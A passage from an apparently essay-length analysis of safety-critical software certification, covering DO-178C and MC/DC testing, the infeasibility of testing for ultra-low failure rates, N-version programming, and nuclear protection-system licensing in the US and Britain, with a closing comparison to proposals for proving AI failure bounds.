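The FAA guide explains much of the difference between DO-178B and DO-178C. DO-178C adds two objectives for parameter files that a program reads separately from its code, and it expands the objectives for quality assurance. At Level D, the developer no longer has to satisfy three objectives about low-level requirements and source code. Level E software gets very little scrutiny under either version.

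### Test coverage and MC/DC

After running the tests, the developer measures how much of the code they exercised. If no test reached a part of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. The code may also be there deliberately, for an option that this aircraft does not use. At Level B, the tests must make each decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

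Suppose the pitch program lowers the nose if the aircraft is airborne (A) and either its pitch angle is too high (B) or its speed is too low (C). In code, the decision is "A and (B or C)". There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: airborne | B: pitch too high | C: speed too low | Lower the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
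| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so A alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would be too few, because they form only three pairs, and if one pair differs only in A and another only in B, the third pair differs in both. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 of these strict tests. For 20 conditions, 21 tests can be enough, out of more than a million possible combinations. DO-178C also accepts a looser form, in which other conditions may change between two tests as long as they do not affect the result.

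For Level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But they would miss the error if a programmer wrote "A and B" and forgot the low-speed condition. Test 4 would catch it, because the faulty program leaves the nose up when it should be lowered.

Even full MC/DC can miss a mistake. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the faulty program passes all four tests. The tests also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, so measuring coverage does not reveal the mistake. The fault appears only when A is false and C is true, meaning the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is low. The software would therefore try to lower the nose of every parked aircraft. Replacing test 2 with a test in which only C is true would reveal the mistake and still satisfy MC/DC with four tests. MC/DC does not specify which set of tests to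 choose, so developers also depend on thoughtful requirements, other tests and reviewers who read the code.

Rushby argues that MC/DC has purposes beyond thorough testing. Because the tests must come from the requirements but achieve high coverage of the code, the requirements must be nearly as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also exposes code that tests based on the requirements cannot reach but that might run in unforeseen circumstances. A developer who used another, equally thorough test method might therefore lose some of these benefits. DO-178B did not state the purpose of each objective, which makes it hard to judge whether a substitute is equivalent.

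### Who checks the work

The developer produces the evidence and the authority checks it, but the authority has too few people to check everything. According to Rushby's 2011 account, European authorities charge applicants for certification work, whereas the FAA does not and relies heavily on Designated Engineering Representatives. The FAA approves these engineers, but they are employed by the companies whose work they oversee. They follow a project throughout and hold formal reviews at set stages, so they can catch a poor plan before the developer builds a program on it.

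Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse. In its defence, he notes that a company's own engineers may know the system better than an outsider could, and that the arrangement puts more people on the task. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. DO-178C's requirement for independence does not remove it either, because a tester may be independent of the programmer while working for the same company.

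FAA engineers still examine some of the evidence themselves. Under the FAA guide, they should, for example, compare a sample of the developer's plans with the quality assurance staff's conclusions about them. They also check whether the developer has explained any code that the tests did not reach and whether suppliers followed the approved plans.

The results then go back into the assessment of the whole aircraft. At the start of the project, the authority consulted the manufacturer and settled which regulations applied and whether unusual features needed special conditions. The manufacturer now has to show that the pitch-control system as installed, with its computers, sensors, actuators and power supplies, meets those regulations and any special conditions. The authority approves the software only as part of the aircraft. If the manufacturer wants to reuse the program on another aircraft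 type, it has to consider the change, because the failure conditions and the program's inputs may differ.

### Rushby's puzzle

For pitch control, the manufacturer has calculated probabilities for the hardware and a record of compliance for the software. The authority accepts them together as evidence that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the safety assessment sets tolerable rates for failure conditions, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and higher software levels require more objectives.

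Nobody derived the extra work at each level from the reduction in permitted failures, and the number of objectives does not follow the permitted probabilities in any obvious way. DO-178B adds 29 objectives between a minor and a major failure condition but only one, MC/DC, between a hazardous and a catastrophic one, although the probability limit becomes 100 times stricter in both cases. The count is a crude measure, since the objectives differ in difficulty and more of them require independence at the higher levels.

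Compliance with DO-178C does not guarantee that a program is free of faults, and developers may even leave known problems in place. Some further argument is therefore needed to explain why more evidence that a program is correct should make it suitable for a function that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, rather than once in ten million. One proposed explanation relies on the probability that the software has no faults at all, since a program without faults would never fail through a fault of its own. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests ways to test this explanation.

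## Why very low failure rates cannot be measured by testing

The puzzle about DO-178C arises because the manufacturer cannot measure how often the finished pitch-control program fails by testing it. Engineers test many products this way, but for a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, the test would have to last about half a million years.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands in a test are a fair random sample from its operational profile. The program passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p needs a test that a program failing that often would pass at most 1 per cent of the time:

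(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

When p is small, this gives n ≥ 4.6 ÷ p, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. For 95 per cent confidence, the 100 becomes 20, and n must be at least about 3 ÷ p. The same formulas apply to a program that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands.

| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
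| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

Accepting less confidence does not help much, since even 50 per cent confidence would take about 79,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result using Bayesian reasoning, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, the assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, unless there were already strong grounds for trusting it.

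Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. The fleet of 5,000 airliners imagined earlier would fly about 500 million hours in its lifetime. Even if the software never failed, that would be only about a ninth of the failure-free hours needed for 99 per cent confidence.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did the calculation for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure of a system that only just meets this target is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. To tell such a system reliably from one ten times worse, testers would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are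 so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

Adding up hours from many copies can also mislead. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will run for two hours. For example, a counter that overflows after a week would not cause a failure in any of those runs.

### Extrapolating from faults already fixed

In practice, developers fix the fault behind each failure and continue testing, and failures usually become less frequent. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and extends it to estimate how reliable the program has become. Because the model uses all the earlier test results, it might seem to avoid the need for the half-million years of testing.

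Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to about 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, with each correction cutting the failure probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value. To meet the ten-hour target, a system that takes ten inputs a second must have a failure probability of no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line, if extended, falls below that level after 23 corrections.

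But nobody can correct a fault that has not shown itself, and the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, exposing it would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates depend on a line fitted to a handful of points continuing for another eleven powers of ten, which no feasible test could confirm.

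Testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system on which total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated mean time to failure less than quadrupled. Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have shown up about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester is very unlikely to find any particular fault of that kind, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years.

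Correcting a fault creates a further difficulty for safety systems, even when the target is modest. The correction can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one, and the tests run before the correction give no upper bound on how much worse. Littlewood therefore thinks the cautious course is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. If a tester who needs 46,000 clean demands finds a fault on demand 40,000, the count goes back to zero.

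### Voting among separately written versions

Identical spares give no protection against software faults. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system, running once a second, would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testing each version to one in a million takes 4.6 million inputs, or 53 days at one a second, but the calculated rate for the whole system also depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

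In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

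Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. The programmers' having studied at the same university does not explain the excess, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, and they failed on the same case 325 times, when chance alone would have produced about two such cases.

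Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. According to Littlewood, versions would tend to fail together even if the teams had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, but would do so on only one in a million if their failures were independent.

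Knight and Leveson limited their claims, since they had studied only one application and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's later analysis of the same data, which found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the gain would have been several hundred times.

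For the most critical systems, even a better experiment could not show that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would judge the system hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

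Cost used to discourage N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to try it again because language models now write programs cheaply. But these versions may not be independent, since programs from a single model could easily share more mistakes than programs from 27 students.

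### Systems that rarely have to act

Butler and Finelli found an exception: testing may be feasible for a system that receives few inputs, each of which takes little time to test. The expected test time is the number of inputs per mission, multiplied by the time to test one input and divided by the permitted failure probability. They calculated it for the same ten-hour target, with a tenth of a second for each test.

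| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They gave it little weight. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, and designers can do little to slow it down. Slower systems generally spend longer on each input, and a tester also needs time to check whether each answer is right. They were writing about real-time control, which they regarded as excluding very slow systems.

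A reactor shutdown system belongs near the bottom of the table. Suppose a plant needs it once a year and its pfd must be below 10⁻⁴. The 46,000 simulated demands would take 32 days at one minute each, or most of a year at ten minutes each. Testers at Sizewell B ran a programme of this kind. Passing the test would support a rate of roughly 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, because the system is needed only once a year. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the pitch-control program, because the aircraft needs it throughout the flight.

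Shutdown systems also fit the coin-tossing model better because their demands come far apart and, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) note in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, many protection systems return to the same initial state after each demand. Software that runs continuously may carry information forward from hour to hour. For an operating system, they argue, a single trial is all the input it receives between start-up and shutdown, and that exact sequence will probably never occur again. They describe a customer who wants credit for 100 million logged hours without a failure. Those hours count only if the software will receive the same distribution of inputs in its new use, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that.

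### What faster simulation leaves open

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about 20 years after their first paper on it. By then computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate enormous amounts of testing. For instance, 5,000 computers, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, would complete 4.6 billion hours in about a year, so the length of the test would no longer be the main obstacle.

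A simulated test needs a harness, which feeds the program its inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each output is right. Either can be wrong, and running the test for longer does not correct the error. In the anti-missile experiment, the 28th program served as the oracle. If its programmer had also made the mistake of comparing cosines, the test would not have detected that mistake in the four students' programs. An assessor who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the oracle misses some dangerous kind of failure cannot honestly claim 99 per cent confidence based on the test, even if it covers billions of hours.

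The test harness may be the harder part to trust. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with a normal signal would have missed this, however long it ran. A simulator meant to support a figure of 10⁻⁹ would have to include conditions that arise once in hundreds of millions of hours, at about the right frequency, and few records exist that could show what those conditions are.

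This limits what people can know before a system enters service, and the software may be more reliable than anyone can show by then. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the downtime figure because a great many switches had been in use.

Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, though other writers often credit it with one, usually a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The paper cites 10⁻⁴ as a British nuclear guideline. In their view, an assessor always shows a claim with a level of confidence, and how strong the claim and the confidence can be depends on the system and on the evidence someone can practically collect. Some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating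 system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. They call it absurd to apply one limit to both, and would rather have designers plan for testing and proof from the start.

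## How nuclear safety software is licensed

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the fuel is still radioactive. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can melt. A protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flow rates. If a reading goes outside its limits, the system shuts the reactor down (a "trip") and starts emergency cooling. Older plants do this with relays and analogue electronics, while many newer ones use software. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain both use numerical targets for accidents at the whole plant, but they disagree about whether the software needs one too.

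### Targets for the whole plant

American engineers mainly use two measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year at one reactor that severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency counts only accidents that release a great deal of radioactivity before people nearby have time to leave. The NRC's customary benchmarks are one in 10,000 per year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release. Russell's figure of one in ten million for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the first benchmark and a hundred times stricter than the second. Calculated frequencies for modern designs are often well below the benchmarks, and other countries set their own, so he may have had a different source in mind.

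The benchmarks guide the NRC's decisions, but the legal test for a licence is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection – not the elimination of all risk", according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). Applicants have historically met this test partly by following detailed rules for a particular kind of reactor.

To estimate the two frequencies, engineers carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, for which ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) is the American standard. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they work out which combinations of further failures would damage the core, using records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years,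 its emergency generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence damages the core with a frequency of

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

Adding up all such sequences gives the core damage frequency.

Software is difficult to fit into this calculation. Suppose a protection system has four identical channels and trips the reactor when any two of them signal a trip. If each channel has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disabled by a hardware failure, three or more will be disabled on about four demands in a billion. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a demand triggers a fault in the program that all four channels run. The pfd rises about 2,500-fold, to about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the software. If the plant needed one trip a year and every failure to trip damaged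 the core, the software alone would use up a tenth of the NRC's benchmark.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the figure for the software, which has the least evidence behind it. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), by researchers from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, still describes the reliability of digital systems as difficult to quantify. Plants have limited operating experience with them, and engineers do not classify their failures consistently. An analyst can enter a figure based on judgement or leave software faults out, but leaving them out has the same effect as entering zero.

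Some analysts take the software's reliability figure from a certificate. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, grades safety equipment by safety integrity level (SIL) and recommends stricter development practices for higher levels. An NRC review of risk assessment in four industries found that analysts used reliability data for SIL-certified equipment directly in their calculations. Littlewood and Strigini had complained in 2011 that people who use the standard still could not agree on what following its practices shows about how dependable a particular system is. If they are right, a precise reliability figure for software can actually represent how much care its developers took.

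### The American rules for digital safety systems

Federal regulations require a protection system to have "high functional reliability" in proportion to its safety function, but they set no numerical target. They also require quality assurance, including checks on the design. Applications since May 1999 must comply with IEEE 603-1991, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. A companion standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, adds criteria for computers. Regulatory Guide 1.152 describes the extent to which the NRC's staff accept the companion standard as a way to satisfy the regulations. Applicants may use another method if they can justify it.

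The NRC staff explained their position on quantitative reliability goals most fully in *Criteria for Digital Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), the guide's first revision. The IEEE standard of the time said that where a plant had reliability goals, proof of meeting them had to cover software as well as hardware. The staff declined to accept quantitative goals as the "sole means" of meeting the regulations, and said that they judged reliability by deterministic criteria. A design either meets such a criterion or does not; one example is that no single failure may disable the protection system. The staff reasoned that software failures come from design errors and do not follow the random pattern of hardware failures.

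DO-178C takes a similar view of aircraft software. As Littlewood and Strigini argued, however, a design error can still cause failures at unpredictable times, so the fact that software failures come from design errors does not rule out a failure probability. It is a better reason not to treat software like a valve, whose failure rate engineers can look up in a table.

The NRC's staff did think that a quantitative estimate, based on analysis, testing and operating experience, could show how much a computer system matters to safety and add to confidence in it. They expected that applicants who set themselves numerical goals would test more. They also accepted records of successful operation as evidence for commercial equipment that a plant wanted to use in a safety system. The third revision of the NRC's *Criteria for Use of Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) kept this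 position.

In July 2023, the NRC issued the fourth revision of the guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023). It endorses the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, with some exceptions. The NRC's February 2023 draft of this revision omits the statement about quantitative goals, probably because the IEEE has deleted the annex on computer reliability that the statement commented on in the 2011 guide. The draft does not replace the statement with a requirement for a failure probability.

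Many of the draft's criteria concern the product, not how it was developed. The same inputs must always produce the same outputs. A message from another channel must not be able to make a safety processor jump to a different part of its program. Any watchdog timer, a device that detects when a processor has locked up, must work independently of that processor and put the system's output into a safe state. Engineers can check each of these features in the finished system. The features make particular kinds of failure less likely, though nobody quantifies by how much.

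The NRC also discourages designers from giving a safety computer other tasks. Under the 2011 guide, all software on a computer that performs a safety function must meet the requirements for safety software. The 2023 draft adds that self-checking features should not make the safety system more complex, although many designers add them to make it more dependable.

Much still depends on the judgement of the NRC staff who conduct licensing reviews. The agency's *Software-Related Uncertainties in the Assurance of Digital Safety Systems* collects expert opinion on what remains uncertain about complex safety software, to support that judgement.

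IEC 60880, the nearest international counterpart to DO-178C, is a standard for software that performs a nuclear plant's most important safety functions. It sets requirements for each stage of the software's life, including specification, design, coding, verification and later modification, but developers do not have to demonstrate a failure rate. When a commenter urged the NRC to consider other countries' experience, its staff replied that they already cited a report that draws on IEC 60880 and other international standards.

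### Defence against a shared software fault

Before protection systems used software, American regulators were already worried about failures that disable every channel at once. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to look for such failures. The NRC's regulations now call for diversity in a protection system "to the extent practical". Diverse equipment works in different ways or responds to different signs of trouble. A reactor must also have two independent means of controlling its chain reaction, based on different design principles, and one must use control rods.

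Software makes the problem worse, because redundant channels often run identical programs. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, accepts that nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail, unless its design is relatively simple. It adds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a common-cause failure is. It can still be possible to work out what such a failure would do to the plant, and the NRC bases its policy on this.

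Suppose a utility wants to replace an analogue protection system with a digital one. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, such as a loss of the water that cools the reactor, its engineers assume that a software fault disables all the digital channels at once. They then calculate whether something else would keep the consequences acceptable. Many plants have a separate system that shuts down the reactor if the normal trip fails, and the engineers may rely on it if the same fault could not disable it. They may also rely on the operators if the control room has suitable displays and controls and there is enough time to act.

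For this analysis, the engineers in effect set the probability of software failure to one, so they need no estimate of the real probability. The NRC, however, has made one rough judgement of probability for the whole class of these failures. It treats them as too unlikely to belong among the accidents that a plant is mainly designed to withstand, so the engineers may use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of pessimistic ones.

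The backup has to differ from the main system in ways that make it unlikely the same fault will disable both. NRC staff warned in 2011 that two manufacturers may use the same processor or license the same operating system. They also noted that separate versions of a program may not fail independently when the teams work from the same requirements, as Knight and Leveson had found with their students. The staff prefer systems with different requirements. For example, one system might trip the reactor on high temperature and another on low coolant flow, so a mistake about temperature limits would affect only one. Researchers have devised a way to score a design's diversity, but the 2024 guidance warns reviewers not to let an applicant rely on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

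In 2023, the Commission relaxed its 1993 policy on common-cause failure. The NRC's staff had asked it, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), to let applicants use risk assessment to decide how much diversity they need, and to allow some designs to have no diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed in May 2023, with edits. Veil (2023) sent the new version to staff that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, and the 2024 guidance implements it.

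Applicants must still look for common-cause failures and analyse each one. They may now show that a failure can reasonably be prevented or its effects limited, or that it is "not risk significant". If the failure is significant and they cannot show that other measures deal with it adequately, they must provide a diverse backup. The backup need not be safety-grade, and a person may operate it. The main control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless applicants can show that a different arrangement is as safe. The amount of analysis depends on the risk. A common-cause failure in the reactor trip system generally needs more rigorous analysis than one in the equipment that cools the control room, because the crew has other ways to deal with a hot control room and can shut down the plant if necessary.

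The change is sensible where a backup would add cost and complexity for little benefit, but it may bring back a difficulty that the earlier approach avoided. To show that a software failure adds little risk, an applicant can assume that the software always fails when the plant needs it and calculate how often the core would then be damaged. If that frequency is acceptable, the applicant needs no failure probability for the software. If the risk is acceptable only when the analyst assumes that the software is very reliable, someone has to justify that assumption, and the evidence for such reliability figures is weak.

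### Claims and evidence in Britain

British nuclear regulation relies less on detailed rules. The operator writes a safety case and has to show that it has reduced risk so far as is reasonably practicable. If the case depends on a computer-based protection system, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator to claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for that system and support the claim with two kinds of evidence.

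ONR calls the first kind "production excellence". The operator must show that the developers followed good practice from the initial specification to the finished system, with suitable standards, quality assurance and comprehensive testing. If the development had weaknesses, the operator must compensate for them. Most of this would be familiar to a developer working under DO-178C.

In the other kind, independent confidence-building measures, people outside the development team examine the finished software. They may, for instance, analyse the code with mathematical tools or run statistical tests on simulated demands. These tests can directly support a modest pfd claim.

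A claimed pfd is useful even when the evidence for it rests partly on judgement. It shows engineers how much of the plant's safety depends on the computer, and therefore what the rest of the design has to provide. It also gives critics a specific claim to challenge. But people may come to mistake a design target for a level of reliability the software has achieved, as many readers of DO-178C do with 10⁻⁹.

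### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B power station, on the east coast of England, has two protection systems, either of which can trip the reactor. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes the primary system as a complex computer-based design with about 100,000 lines of code. To maximise its availability, it does much more than a simple trip requires, such as testing its own hardware extensively and managing its spare channels. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was completely correct. The system was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³.

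The secondary system has fewer functions, uses hard-wired equipment and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini give a required pfd of 10⁻⁷ for the whole protection system, ten thousand times stricter than the 10⁻³ required of the primary system alone. The computer therefore had to provide only a small part of the protection. If Sizewell B is cited as a case where software met a numerical target, that target is 10⁻³.

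The failure rates of the primary and secondary systems can be multiplied only if the systems fail independently, and they may not, just as the students' programs did not. If they do, a primary system with a failure rate of 10⁻³ and a secondary system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷. But if the secondary system fails on one in ten of the demands where the primary fails, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. That is a thousand times too often, even though each system meets its own target.

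Littlewood, who was involved in assessing the plant in the early 1990s, later worked out with Rushby a way around this difficulty. They ask how likely it is that the secondary system has any design fault that could ever make it fail to trip the reactor. (They leave out hardware failures, which they consider small by comparison and easy to add.) Let p be the primary system's pfd and q the chance that the secondary system contains such a fault. Both systems can fail on the same demand only if the primary fails and the secondary is faulty, so

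probability that both fail ≤ p × q.

The multiplication is valid here because whether the secondary system has such a fault does not depend on which demand comes next. With p at 10⁻³ and q at 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷. The bound is cautious because it allows for a faulty secondary system failing every time the primary does.

The formula requires known values of p and q, but assessors have only beliefs about them. Those beliefs may be connected. For example, an assessor who discovers that the designers misunderstood how the reactor behaves will lose confidence in both systems. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for this by estimating three quantities instead of two. They offered the method years after the plant was licensed, so it does not describe the argument that regulators accepted. But it explains why a very simple backup can help so much.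 Assessors have some chance of becoming confident that a small system has no faults, but they could hardly do so for 100,000 lines of code.

Letting either system trip the reactor makes a missed trip less likely but an unnecessary one more likely, because a false alarm from either system is enough to cause it. An unnecessary trip usually means lost electricity and some extra stress on equipment. An airliner's pitch-control program has no safe state as simple as a reactor shutdown, so a backup that just switched pitch control off would not be adequate.

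### The UK EPR

The next reactor design proposed for Britain was the EPR, from the French companies Areva and EDF. Littlewood and Strigini report that its protection system needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B. They called it discouraging that requirements were getting stricter without matching progress in ways to check them. If a plant needs its protection system once a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion years, or about 10⁻¹³ per hour, which is about 10,000 times stricter than the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

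Computers alone could hardly support such a claim. The British guideline that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 was 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based system. Even if a plant had two such systems that failed completely independently, their combined failure probability would be 10⁻⁸, still ten times too high. Direct testing would not help either, because running 4.6 billion simulated demands at one a minute would take nearly 9,000 years.

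In 2009, British regulators objected that the EPR relied heavily on two complex, closely interconnected computer-based systems, so a fault in one might spread to the other or disable both. That November, they and the French and Finnish regulators publicly asked for improvements to the design. For the British version, the companies agreed to claim lower reliability for the computer-based systems and to add a backup protection system that does not use computers. ONR accepted the design in December 2012.

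The numerical target showed how heavily the designers were relying on their computers, and a backup was added to reduce that reliance, but the target did not produce a measurement of the software. American policy could have led to a similar backup without any figure for the software, since it would have required the designers to assume a common-cause failure and show that the plant could cope.

### How the two regimes compare

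| Country | What the number applies to | Number asked for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whole plant | Core damage below about 10⁻⁴ per year, as a benchmark | Probabilistic risk assessment |
| United States | Digital protection system | None | Quality assurance, design criteria, and analysis of common-cause failures |
| Britain | Computer-based protection system | A claimed pfd, such as 10⁻³ for Sizewell B's primary system | Production excellence and independent checks, including statistical testing |
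| Britain | Whole protection function | 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B, 10⁻⁹ for the UK EPR | Claims for the separate systems, and reasons to think they will not fail together |

Russell's premise that safety-critical industries demand a numerical bound fits British nuclear software better than American nuclear software or aircraft software. Even in Britain, the reliability claimed for the software is modest, and other equipment has to provide the rest. An AI developer who followed this example would have to justify a failure probability of perhaps one in 1,000 for the model and provide a separate safeguard that does not share the model's weaknesses. Like a reactor, the model would also need a safe state that the safeguard could put it in.

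Russell also holds that the developer must justify the bound before the system goes into service. Sizewell B supports this less well, because the regulators licensed the system before statistical testing had demonstrated the 10⁻³ figure. They relied on other evidence to accept that claim.

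## The view that process certification defeats the demand for proof

Airlines have flown passengers on fly-by-wire aircraft since the 1980s, and nobody has shown in advance that the software on any of them would fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators approved it on evidence about how its developers had specified, built and tested it, and flying became extremely safe. If that evidence was enough for software that can crash an airliner, it seems unfair to reject deep learning for lacking a proven failure rate, which Russell would require of AI companies but regulators have never required of Airbus or Boeing.

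The argument's facts are largely right for aviation, though British nuclear regulators do ask for a modest reliability figure. But it is doubtful that what aviation regulators have accepted shows what anyone should accept from AI.

### Who argues this about AI

That form of the argument is a reconstruction. People who write about AI have stated parts of it, but apparently nobody has put them together.

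In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compares fears of a sudden catastrophe from superintelligence to fears that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. He says nobody would be so stupid. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and he thinks AI is a similar engineering problem. He doesn't mention software certification or failure rates. He also wants designers to hard-wire a system's objectives so that it cannot, by construction, produce an output that violates its guardrails. This is closer to Russell's position than to a defence of approving software on its developer's records.

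The complaint about unequal treatment has come up among engineers who are writing guidance for machine learning in aircraft. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a mailing list of safety engineers that opinion was split on whether a trained model has a failure rate, as it had been for conventional software. An EASA paper accepts failure rates for trained models, which Pai thinks contradicts the agency's position that software has none. He only asked for other engineers' views. In principle, EASA could remove the contradiction by asking for failure rates for all software or for none.

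### An older defence of approval without numbers

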